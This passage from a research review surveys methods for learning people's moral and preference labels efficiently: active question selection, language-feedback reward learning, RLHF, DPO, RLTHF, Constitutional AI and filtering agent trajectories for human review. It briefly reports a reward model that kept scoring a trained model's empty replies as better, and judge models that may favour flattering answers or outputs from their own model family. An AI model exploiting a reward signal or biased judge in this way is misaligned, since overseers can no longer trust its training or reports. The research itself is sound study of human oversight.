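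The example with three candidates shows how this can happen. After two answers, the method gives the weight 0.8 a probability of 97.6% and 0.2 about three in ten million. Suppose the person then decides that deliveries matter much more, so that 0.2 becomes the right weight. The best question for detecting the change would offer 13 more people helped against seven more packages, because 0.2 predicts that the person will choose the packages, while 0.5 and 0.8 both predict the helpful run. But because the method has nearly ruled out 0.2, it calculates that this question is worth about a fifteenth as much as asking again about seven people and 13 packages.

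If the method does ask that question again, the person chooses the packages. After two such answers the method favours 0.5, which is still wrong. A method that picked questions at random would eventually ask the one that reveals the change.

Keswani and colleagues suggest that a learner could ignore a person's first few answers or give recent ones more weight. Either would help if people start out unsure and then settle into stable views. But ignoring the first ten of 50 answers discards a fifth of the labels, and those labels would have been useful if the person's views were stable from the start. The designer also has to know beforehand that the early answers are unreliable.

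The benefit of choosing questions depends on which of the two kinds of noise is present. In the first kind, the person's weights stay fixed and only close calls are uncertain. The Bayesian learner then outperformed random questioning after as few as 20 answers, even at a fairly high noise level. The boundary learner lost its advantage as the noise grew, presumably because the questions nearest the boundary are the close calls. In the second kind, the weights themselves vary, so a person may care more about waiting time on one question and more about dependents on the next. Choosing questions hardly helped in this case. Either kind could lead a person to answer the same question differently twice, so a designer can't tell which is present from studies of human inconsistency that only count changed answers.

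All of these results come from simulations, as the authors acknowledge. A proper test would ask real people both chosen and random questions, and the authors expect it to be expensive and slow. Until someone runs that test, the useful evidence is about which of the simulated people real people resemble.

### Twenty people explain their choices

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee that was writing the rules. They discussed which facts about a patient should count, then chose between two patients in each of three comparisons and explained why. The patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, time on the waiting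 list and past serious crimes.

Half of the participants used thresholds or treated features in other ways that a simple weighted sum can't represent. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others considered dependents only if they were young. Several counted waiting time only once it reached five to ten years, having heard at the start of the interview that patients on dialysis live for about that long.

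A linear model cannot represent that last rule. Someone who starts counting at five years sees no difference between waiting one year and waiting four, but a large one between four years and six. A linear model multiplies the years by a weight, so it must treat the three-year gap as more important than the two-year gap, or both as worth nothing. Better questions would only help the learner find the least bad weight sooner.

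Many participants also ignored small differences, even in features they considered important, and some would use features such as dependents only to break ties. Some used fairness to limit which features could count at all. Past behaviour mattered to some because it predicts whether the patient will look after the new kidney, and to others because they thought patients who had behaved irresponsibly deserved lower priority. People with these different reasons might give the same answer about a heavy drinker but different answers about one who has since recovered. A model that stores only their answers will not distinguish between them until they are asked about recovery.

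Four of the 20 people changed an opinion during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements, some of whom said more information about the patients might change their minds. These proportions don't generalise to all moral judgements, because the sample is small and two of the three comparisons came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, which had already found that people often change their answers to them. People's explanations may also be neater than the actual process behind their choices. Still, one short interview per person was enough to reveal all three departures that Keswani and colleagues had simulated: thresholds, hidden information and changes of mind.

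A model with a handful of weights can learn from 25 answers but can't represent a threshold, while a language model like HuMAL's prior can represent one but needs many more labels to find it. In the simulation paper, Keswani and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the learner considers both weighted sums and if-then rules. Choosing informative questions is much harder with so many possible models, and they leave that problem to future work.

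Thirteen interviewees thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and most (17) urged caution and recommended substantial human oversight.

### Asking for a remark instead of a choice

The participants could state their thresholds in a sentence. A learner that can only ask either-or questions would need a series of comparisons on both sides of a threshold to find it. So besides choosing better questions, designers can let people give richer answers, as DROPJ does by asking whether safety was the reason for a choice.

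Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined the two ideas in robotics in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*. The person watches a single trajectory and says how it should change, for example "move farther from the stove". Two pretrained networks turn trajectories and remarks into lists of numbers in the same space. Adding the remark's numbers to the trajectory's gives the numbers for an imaginary improved trajectory. The reward model then learns that the person prefers this trajectory to the original, using the same formula as Peschl's method.

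The method also learns from what the person chose not to say. Someone who mentions the stove when they could have commented on speed or height probably cares most about the stove. The training therefore ranks the improvement the person asked for above improvements described by other remarks, which are sampled from a list.

The robot chooses the next trajectory to maximise the information it expects from the person's remark, rather than from an either-or answer. A good trajectory is one where the robot can't predict the remark but the person can easily make it. In simulations with two robot arms, this method improved the reward model faster than showing random trajectories, and random trajectories with remarks did better than random pairs with comparisons.

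Hirota and colleagues then ran three studies with ten people each, in which a real robot arm had to pick up a spoon in a toy kitchen without hitting a pan. Users rated remarks 23.9% higher on average than comparisons, and remarks were 11.3% more time-efficient. Choosing the trajectories actively rather than at random raised the ratings by a further 8.31% on average. The first two figures appeared in an earlier version of the work, *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), so only the 8.31% is evidence about active choice.

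That is a modest gain in how ten people rated the system, and it doesn't measure how many labels they were spared. The project's web page, *Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, does report a statistically significant result, but it is for using remarks instead of comparisons. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that a better kind of answer helped more than a better choice of question. The two gains come from separate studies with different participants, so I wouldn't rely on the exact ratio.

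Networks would need more preparation to interpret remarks about morality than remarks about a spoon. Those in the kitchen study learned from 321 trajectories and 496 sentences, built around three properties: the arm's speed, its distance from the pan and its success with the spoon. They would not reliably represent a remark about anything else. For a text adventure, someone would have to collect examples that cover ownership, consent and self-defence before the learner could interpret "don't take things from people who are at home". After that, one such remark might replace dozens of ratings of individual thefts.

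A robot can also work out what to ask about. *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a 2026 conference paper, looks at how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If a person always keeps a cup upright but carries it at different heights, the demonstrations show that keeping it upright matters but leave the importance of height unclear. The robot tells the person in plain language which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address them. In a simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, this method recovered the intended reward significantly better than random queries did.

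Variation may also mean that the person doesn't care how high the cup is, which is a reason for the robot to ask rather than guess. The check would also suit Peschl's method, which learns norms from demonstrations and cannot detect that the demonstrators never met a situation that mattered. However, the check can also miss something that matters, because it only compares features that somebody has already listed, and a robot would not ask about one missing from the list.

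## Language models: sending only the hard cases to people

Developers train chatbots on human comparisons much like those in Peschl's method, but they need far more of them. HH-RLHF, the Anthropic collection that Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used in *RLTHF*, has 161,000 training examples. Each contains a conversation, two possible replies and a person's choice of the more helpful or less harmful one. Assuming each choice took a minute, one person would need about 2,700 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. Another language model can make these choices much faster, so developers have to decide which comparisons still need a person.

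### How comparisons train a language model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns from the choices to score replies, using the same formula as Peschl's method. The language model then learns to write high-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

A newer method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), does without the reward model. For a prompt x, a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, training lowers

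L = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))]).

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start the two models are identical and the loss is log 2 = 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.63. The loss would be the same if the preferred reply had become half as probable and the rejected one an eighth as probable, because it depends only on the difference between the two log ratios.

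DPO therefore trains the model directly against the rejected reply, which HuMAL never does with a condemned action. DPO also avoids the problem that a negative weight would cause in HuMAL, because its loss flattens out as it approaches zero and can't go below it.

Both methods assume the labels are correct, so a wrong label trains the model towards the worse reply. When a labelling model replaces some of the human labelling, researchers need to identify which of its labels are wrong.

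### RLTHF: looking for labels that don't fit

Reinforcement Learning from Targeted Human Feedback (RLTHF) begins by having GPT-4o label every pair. Measured against the reference labels, GPT-4o's labels were 74.7% accurate on HH-RLHF and 78.8% accurate on TL;DR, a set of 93,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. If people then relabelled a random 6% of HH-RLHF, they would correct only about 6% of the mistakes, and accuracy would rise to about 76.2%.

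To find the mistakes, Xu and colleagues train a reward model on GPT-4o's labels and apply it to the same pairs. For each pair they compute

Δ = r(the reply GPT-4o preferred) − r(the reply GPT-4o rejected),

where r is the reward model's score. The reward model learns the patterns that hold across most of the labels. A label that fits these patterns gets a large positive Δ, and one that contradicts them gets a Δ near or below zero.

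RLTHF ranks the pairs by Δ and looks for sharp bends in the resulting curve. If the upper bend is at Δ = 2, RLTHF keeps GPT-4o's labels for pairs above it. Below −2, the reward model's scores contradict GPT-4o's labels as strongly as they support the labels above 2, so RLTHF reverses those labels without human review. People start labelling at −2, where the scores contradict GPT-4o's label but not strongly enough for RLTHF to reverse it.

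The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on GPT-4o's labels from the upper part of the ranking. RLTHF leaves out the doubtful labels further down, with more left out in early rounds. The new reward model produces a new ranking, and people label another batch.

This process runs on a random quarter of the dataset, and the final reward model then labels the rest. For HH-RLHF, the method used human labels for 6% of the whole dataset, about 9,700 pairs, and reached 89.6% accuracy. For TL;DR, it used 7%, about 6,500 pairs, and reached 88.0%. The gain per label was 15.9 times as large on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as large on TL;DR, as when people labeled the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

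Those ratios probably overstate the value of choosing the pairs. In the random baseline, the researchers mixed human labels with GPT-4o's, apparently without repeating the human labels or removing doubtful ones. RLTHF does both. When the researchers switched off both steps in a test that began with labels from the smaller GPT-4o mini, accuracy on HH-RLHF rose from 75.0% to only 75.8% after five rounds, compared with 87.7% for the full method. So even well-chosen human labels helped little among so many uncorrected mistakes. A fair test would apply both steps to the random baseline too.

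It would also help to know how well a reward model performs when trained only on the 9,700 human labels. Those labels cover 6% of the full dataset, which is 24% of the quarter that RLTHF works on, so people label nearly as many pairs in that quarter as GPT-4o gets wrong.

Xu and colleagues collected no new human labels for these experiments but used ones that people had given years earlier, after changing many of them. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed those it disagreed with (25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR), reasoning that tired or biased annotators had made many mistakes. But labels changed to agree with one reward model are easier for another to predict, and changing them required the full set of human labels that RLTHF is supposed to make unnecessary.

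Models trained on the changed labels did better, which supports the reversals. The researchers trained a small language model with DPO on each set of labels, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each trained model's replies with those of the same model before DPO. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won.

| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF (%) | TL;DR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
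| GPT-4o and randomly chosen human labels | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| RLTHF | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| All human labels, after the reversals | 55.7 | 60.2 |
| All human labels, as people gave them | 51.0 | 59.4 |

RLTHF beat even the full set of human labels, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its removal of noisy labels. With 4,000 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so its lead of just over 2 points is suggestive, but repeated training runs might change it.

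The summaries have little to do with moral values, and HH-RLHF is only partly about them, since it mixes harmlessness with ordinary helpfulness. The reversals can overrule unusual opinions as well as careless answers, because a reward model trained on everybody's choices can't distinguish the two. Overruling a few unusual opinions does little harm with summaries, but in a system like HuMAL it would erase the personal values that the labels were meant to teach.

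RLTHF can also miss mistakes that GPT-4o makes consistently. If GPT-4o always preferred the more flattering reply, the reward model would learn that pattern and give those labels a high Δ, so they wouldn't be sent to people for review. Xu and colleagues do have people check a few of the top-ranked labels before continuing, but these make up less than 0.1% of the data. For a quarter of HH-RLHF, that is at most 40 pairs, and checking 40 pairs would have only about a one in three chance of catching a mistake that affects 1% of the trusted labels.

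### Learning where people help

In their 2024 work on hybrid preferences, Lester James Miranda and colleagues looked for the mixture of human and machine labels that would produce the best reward model, whereas RLTHF looks for individual labels that are probably wrong. They collected both a human and a machine label for each comparison in a dataset, trained reward models on many mixtures, and fitted a model that predicts how well a mixture will perform from the kinds of comparisons people label in it. For new data, a router picks the mixture with the best predicted performance.

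The chosen mixtures of human and machine labels produced better reward models than either kind alone. The human labels came from real people, but the task was general preference between chatbot replies. Comparisons with a moderate safety concern or a moderately complex request were among those that benefited from a human label. This is plausible, since clear cases are easy for a model and people may also disagree about the hardest ones.

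The router has to learn from comparisons that already have both labels, so it saves work only from the next dataset on. For a single user of HuMAL, labelling that first set could easily take more work than the router would later save. The user would also have to do this labelling personally, because a crowd's labels would show only where a model differs from the crowd.

### A few hundred expert labels at Google

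*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a system Google uses to recognise adverts that break its policies. A language model first labels a large number of adverts as, for example, clickbait or harmless. The system then sorts each set into clusters of similar adverts and looks for places where a clickbait cluster overlaps a harmless one. From these overlaps, it sends experts the pairs of adverts that are most similar but have different labels.

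The two examples in such a pair lie on opposite sides of the model's decision boundary, so the experts' answers help correct it. The method would be good at finding two text-adventure scenes that differ by one important word, such as whether a troll raises or drops his axe, as long as the model had labelled them differently. If the model had labelled attacking the troll as harmless in both scenes, nobody would be asked about either.

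Some of the experts' answers train the model and others test it, and the cycle repeats until the model stops improving. Krause and Chang measure agreement by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where p is how often two raters agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If 95% of adverts are harmless, a model that calls every advert harmless agrees with an expert 95% of the time, but its κ is 0.

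The experiment compared two small models, each trained either on about 100,000 crowdworker labels or on the experts' labels. The experts labelled about 400 training examples for an easier task and 250 for a harder one.

| Model size and task | κ with experts, after crowd labels | κ with experts, after expert labels | κ between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
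| 1.8 billion parameters, harder | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

About 40% of the selected adverts broke the rules. If the larger model also flagged 40%, its improvement from 0.36 to 0.56 on the easier task means it agreed with experts on 79% of adverts instead of 69%, while the experts agreed with each other on 91%. The smaller model barely improved, but it did no worse with a tiny fraction of the labels.

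The reduction in these experiments is 250-fold for the easier task and 400-fold for the harder one. The 10,000-fold figure in the title refers to larger models in production, for which Krause and Chang give no scores. Testing needed about 250 more labels for the easier task and 150 for the harder one, and two experts rated each example. If every rating is counted, the reduction is about 77-fold for the easier task and 125-fold for the harder one.

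We cannot tell how much of this comes from the selection, because the crowdworkers and the experts differed in skill as well as in what they labelled. Agreement between the crowd's labels and the experts' was only κ = 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. A control model trained on expert labels for 400 random adverts would surely do badly, because clickbait makes up less than 1% of real traffic and the sample would contain at most about four examples of it. Choosing the adverts at random from those the first model had flagged would make a harder control. The test adverts were also borderline cases selected in the same way as the training examples, which favours the model trained on those examples.

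The experts were real people, but they were applying a company's policy rather than their own moral values. Krause and Chang found that their method reliably beats crowd labels only when the experts' agreement is above about 0.8. Personal moral labels may not reach that level in close cases. At the lowest consistency in the larger kidney study, two answers from the same person to a divisive question match 76% of the time, which is a κ of 0.52 if the two answers are equally common. A method that selects the closest cases would use nearly all of a person's labels on the questions they answer least reliably.

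### Does selection beat a random draw?

For language models, several studies have now included the control that Krause and Chang left out, and the results conflict. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found little or no benefit from choosing which comparisons to label. They trained small language models with DPO while the models wrote new replies to the same kinds of prompts. In one version, they picked pairs of replies at random for labelling. In the other, they chose the prompts on which the model's replies were least predictable, then the pairs for which the model's own probabilities implied the largest difference in quality. Both versions used the same number of labels, all from a reward model or another language model.

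On prompts about harmlessness, the researchers tested four labelling models with each of three trained models. Active selection had a higher average win rate than random selection in six of the twelve combinations and a lower one in the other six. When GPT-5-mini supplied the labels, the average win rate was 3 to 19 percentage points higher with random selection for all three trained models.

Active selection did help where training was unstable. With labels from a reward model called Beaver, random selection lowered Gemma-2B's accuracy on standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points over three runs, and the results varied widely between runs. Active selection left accuracy unchanged. A designer who can train the model only once might reasonably use active selection to reduce the risk of such a drop.

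Each cycle of labelling and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds without it. The delay is hard to justify when a model supplies the labels, but it matters less when people do. If a person spent a minute on each of 64 comparisons in a cycle, active selection would add less than 5% to that time. *ActiveDPO* (2025) also argues that good human labels usually cost far more than computing time. It reports that its method of choosing comparisons beat random selection with two language models, on both summaries and long answers to questions. But another active method did well with one of those models and worse than random selection with the other, so a designer can't assume that active selection will always help.

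*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) claims a much larger saving. Thirty language models from 12 families reply to each prompt, and a reward model estimates the quality of each reply and how uncertain that estimate is. A selection rule then picks two replies, and a large language model labels the pair. The best selection rules matched or beat fixed rules, including random selection, with a sixth of the labelled data.

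The rules that worked best choose pairs with a large expected difference in quality. Suppose reply A has an estimated quality between 0.5 and 1.5, B between −1.2 and −0.8, and C between −2 and 1. One of the new rules, DeltaUCB, picks A and C because A might be much better than C. A rule that picks only the pair for which it is least certain which reply is better would choose B and C. The reward model may learn less from comparing A and C, but the language model gets a clearer example of a good reply next to a bad one.

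Sending only the hard cases to people is a different aim from learning what one person values. When one reply is obviously better, a machine can usually supply the label, so a person's time is better used on questions whose answers the machine can't predict. The pair of replies that would teach a language model the most may therefore be one that a machine can label.

The source of the replies may explain some of the conflict between the two studies. Oh, Lee and colleagues used a single model to write all the replies to a prompt, so a random pair was probably about as good as any other. Melikidze and colleagues used thirty models of very different ability, so there was more to gain from choosing pairs. The two studies also tested different rules for choosing pairs, so the source of the replies may not explain all of the conflict.

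HuMAL differs from both. All its samples come from one agent, but most show the agent opening doors or walking about, and ratings of those samples provide very little information. Every pair of replies, by contrast, yields at least a preference. A weak result for active selection among replies therefore doesn't count against filtering out actions with no moral significance, though it is better evidence against complicated rules for choosing among the remaining samples.

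### When a model supplies all the labels

In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method that uses no human labels for harmlessness. They wrote a list of principles and had a language model use them to criticise and rewrite its own replies to harmful requests. They then trained the model on the rewritten replies. Next, a model judged which of two replies better followed a principle, and they trained a reward model on these judgements. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

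When people label harmful replies themselves, they have to provide new ratings if the values change. In Constitutional AI, the developer instead edits the principles and has the model relabel everything. A user could in theory write down their own values in the same way, which would take far less time than HuMAL's thousand ratings. They would still have to check that the model interpreted the principles as intended.

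Machine labels are now common in training open models. Melikidze and colleagues name Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 as models trained on comparisons scored by language models. Some developers no longer use a judge. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, they paired replies from a large and a small model of the same family and counted the large model's reply as better. This is sensible for teaching competence, but a larger model's reply to a moral question isn't necessarily more moral.

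Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* describes a similar change in enforcement. By the end of 2025, Google's systems instantly reviewed most new ads of one common type and blocked harmful ones at submission. Krause and Chang, also at Google, still use human experts as the standard their models have to match.

People also do work other than comparing answers. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Dwarkesh points to job listings for lawyers, consultants and other specialists at companies that supply training data. He writes that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who produce example answers, explain their reasoning and write rubrics, which are guides for scoring answers. Dwarkesh is a commentator, not a developer, but his account suggests that the amount of human work hasn't simply shrunk. Like a principle, a rubric can save labels because a model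 can apply it to any number of answers.

The experiments by Xu and colleagues support the case for machine labels better than their own discussion suggests. Replacing all the original human labels with GPT-4o's before training lowered the win rate only from 51.0% to 49.2% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 59.2% on TL;DR. Machine labels are also cheap, and crowdworkers' labels aren't a very high standard, as their disagreement with those of Google's experts shows.

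A labelling model may also be more consistent than a group of people, but consistent mistakes do more damage than random ones. Suppose people choose the wrong reply at random 25% of the time. Over many similar comparisons, the right reply still gets 75% of the labels, so a reward model can learn to prefer it. A labelling model that is always wrong about sarcasm and right about everything else has the same error rate if 25% of the comparisons involve sarcasm. But every label on those comparisons is wrong, so the reward model learns the wrong preference about sarcasm however many labels it gets.

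RLTHF provides some evidence of this. When Xu and colleagues ran it using only GPT-4o mini's labels, accuracy on HH-RLHF stayed between 73.5% and 75.7% for five rounds. Retraining a reward model on those labels could not reveal GPT-4o mini's mistakes.

Lee and colleagues give a more extreme example of a labelling model passing its flaws to the model it trains. As Gemma-2B trained on Beaver's labels, its replies shrank from an average of 206 characters to 4 after 300 steps. After 500 steps, all 16 replies in a sample were empty. Beaver still labelled the trained model's replies as better than the original model's more than 70% of the time. Anyone who read a few of those replies would have stopped the training.

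Beaver is a fairly old reward model, and better ones did much less damage. With labels from GPT-5-mini or the newer reward model Skywork, average benchmark accuracy on the harmlessness task never changed by more than about 1.2 points. Strong models can still have smaller biases, which are harder to notice than an empty reply. Xu and colleagues used Claude as their final judge partly because GPT models, which had supplied the labels, might favour output from their own family. They also asked the judge to prefer concise replies, because language models tend to overrate long ones.

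For personal moral values, even an unbiased model would need to be told whose values to apply. Without that information, it can only supply a general opinion, which HuMAL's moral prior already provides.

### Selecting the runs of tool-using agents

Language models increasingly work as agents that use software tools, and their trajectories take much longer to judge than a pair of replies. In *Counsel* (2026), people checked errors that a judge model had flagged in such trajectories. They needed about 20 minutes for each customer-service task and 30 for each data-analysis task. At those rates, checking all 225 trajectories in the dataset once takes 82 hours. A HuMAL participant, at 10 seconds per label, could rate 120 samples in the time it takes to check one customer-service trajectory.

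Some new datasets divide the work between ordinary and senior reviewers. For *OSReward* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer, an automatic filter first removed runs spoiled by network failures and similar problems. Three people then judged each remaining run. Unanimous verdicts were final, and two senior reviewers discussed the other cases together. The labelling took roughly 800 hours, including a later recheck of the hardest cases. This process saves the senior reviewers' time, but three people still have to judge every run that passes the filter.

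*TraceDance* (2026) comes closer to what HuMAL's filter does. It searches records of agents in real use for a behaviour someone has asked about and builds tests from what it finds. In a sample of 100 of its selections, both human reviewers confirmed the behaviour in 84. That precision is far better than the rough estimate for HuMAL's prior, but the reviewers saw only records the system had selected, so the result does not measure recall. When a panel of language models graded agents on these tests, its pass-or-fail verdicts matched people's 81% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other, though the panel tended to give higher scores than people did.

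*OpenClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of faults in how agents carry out tasks, lets us estimate how much reading a filter saves. People independently judged 300 trajectories that already had machine labels and found 25 with a fault. The machine had flagged all 25, plus 20 that people considered normal. A person who read only the flagged trajectories would have read 45 instead of 300 without missing any of the faulty ones. At 20 minutes each, that is 15 hours instead of 100.

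This estimate assumes that people's final verdicts are right, though for 22 of 140 trajectories, two annotators initially disagreed about whether there was a fault. In addition, most of the faults were gaps in the agent's ability, which are probably easier for a machine to detect than subtle moral wrongs.

The sample is also too small to rule out rare harms. People found no faults in the 255 trajectories that the machine had not flagged, but even if this sample is representative, up to 1.2% of unflagged trajectories could contain a fault, at 95% confidence.
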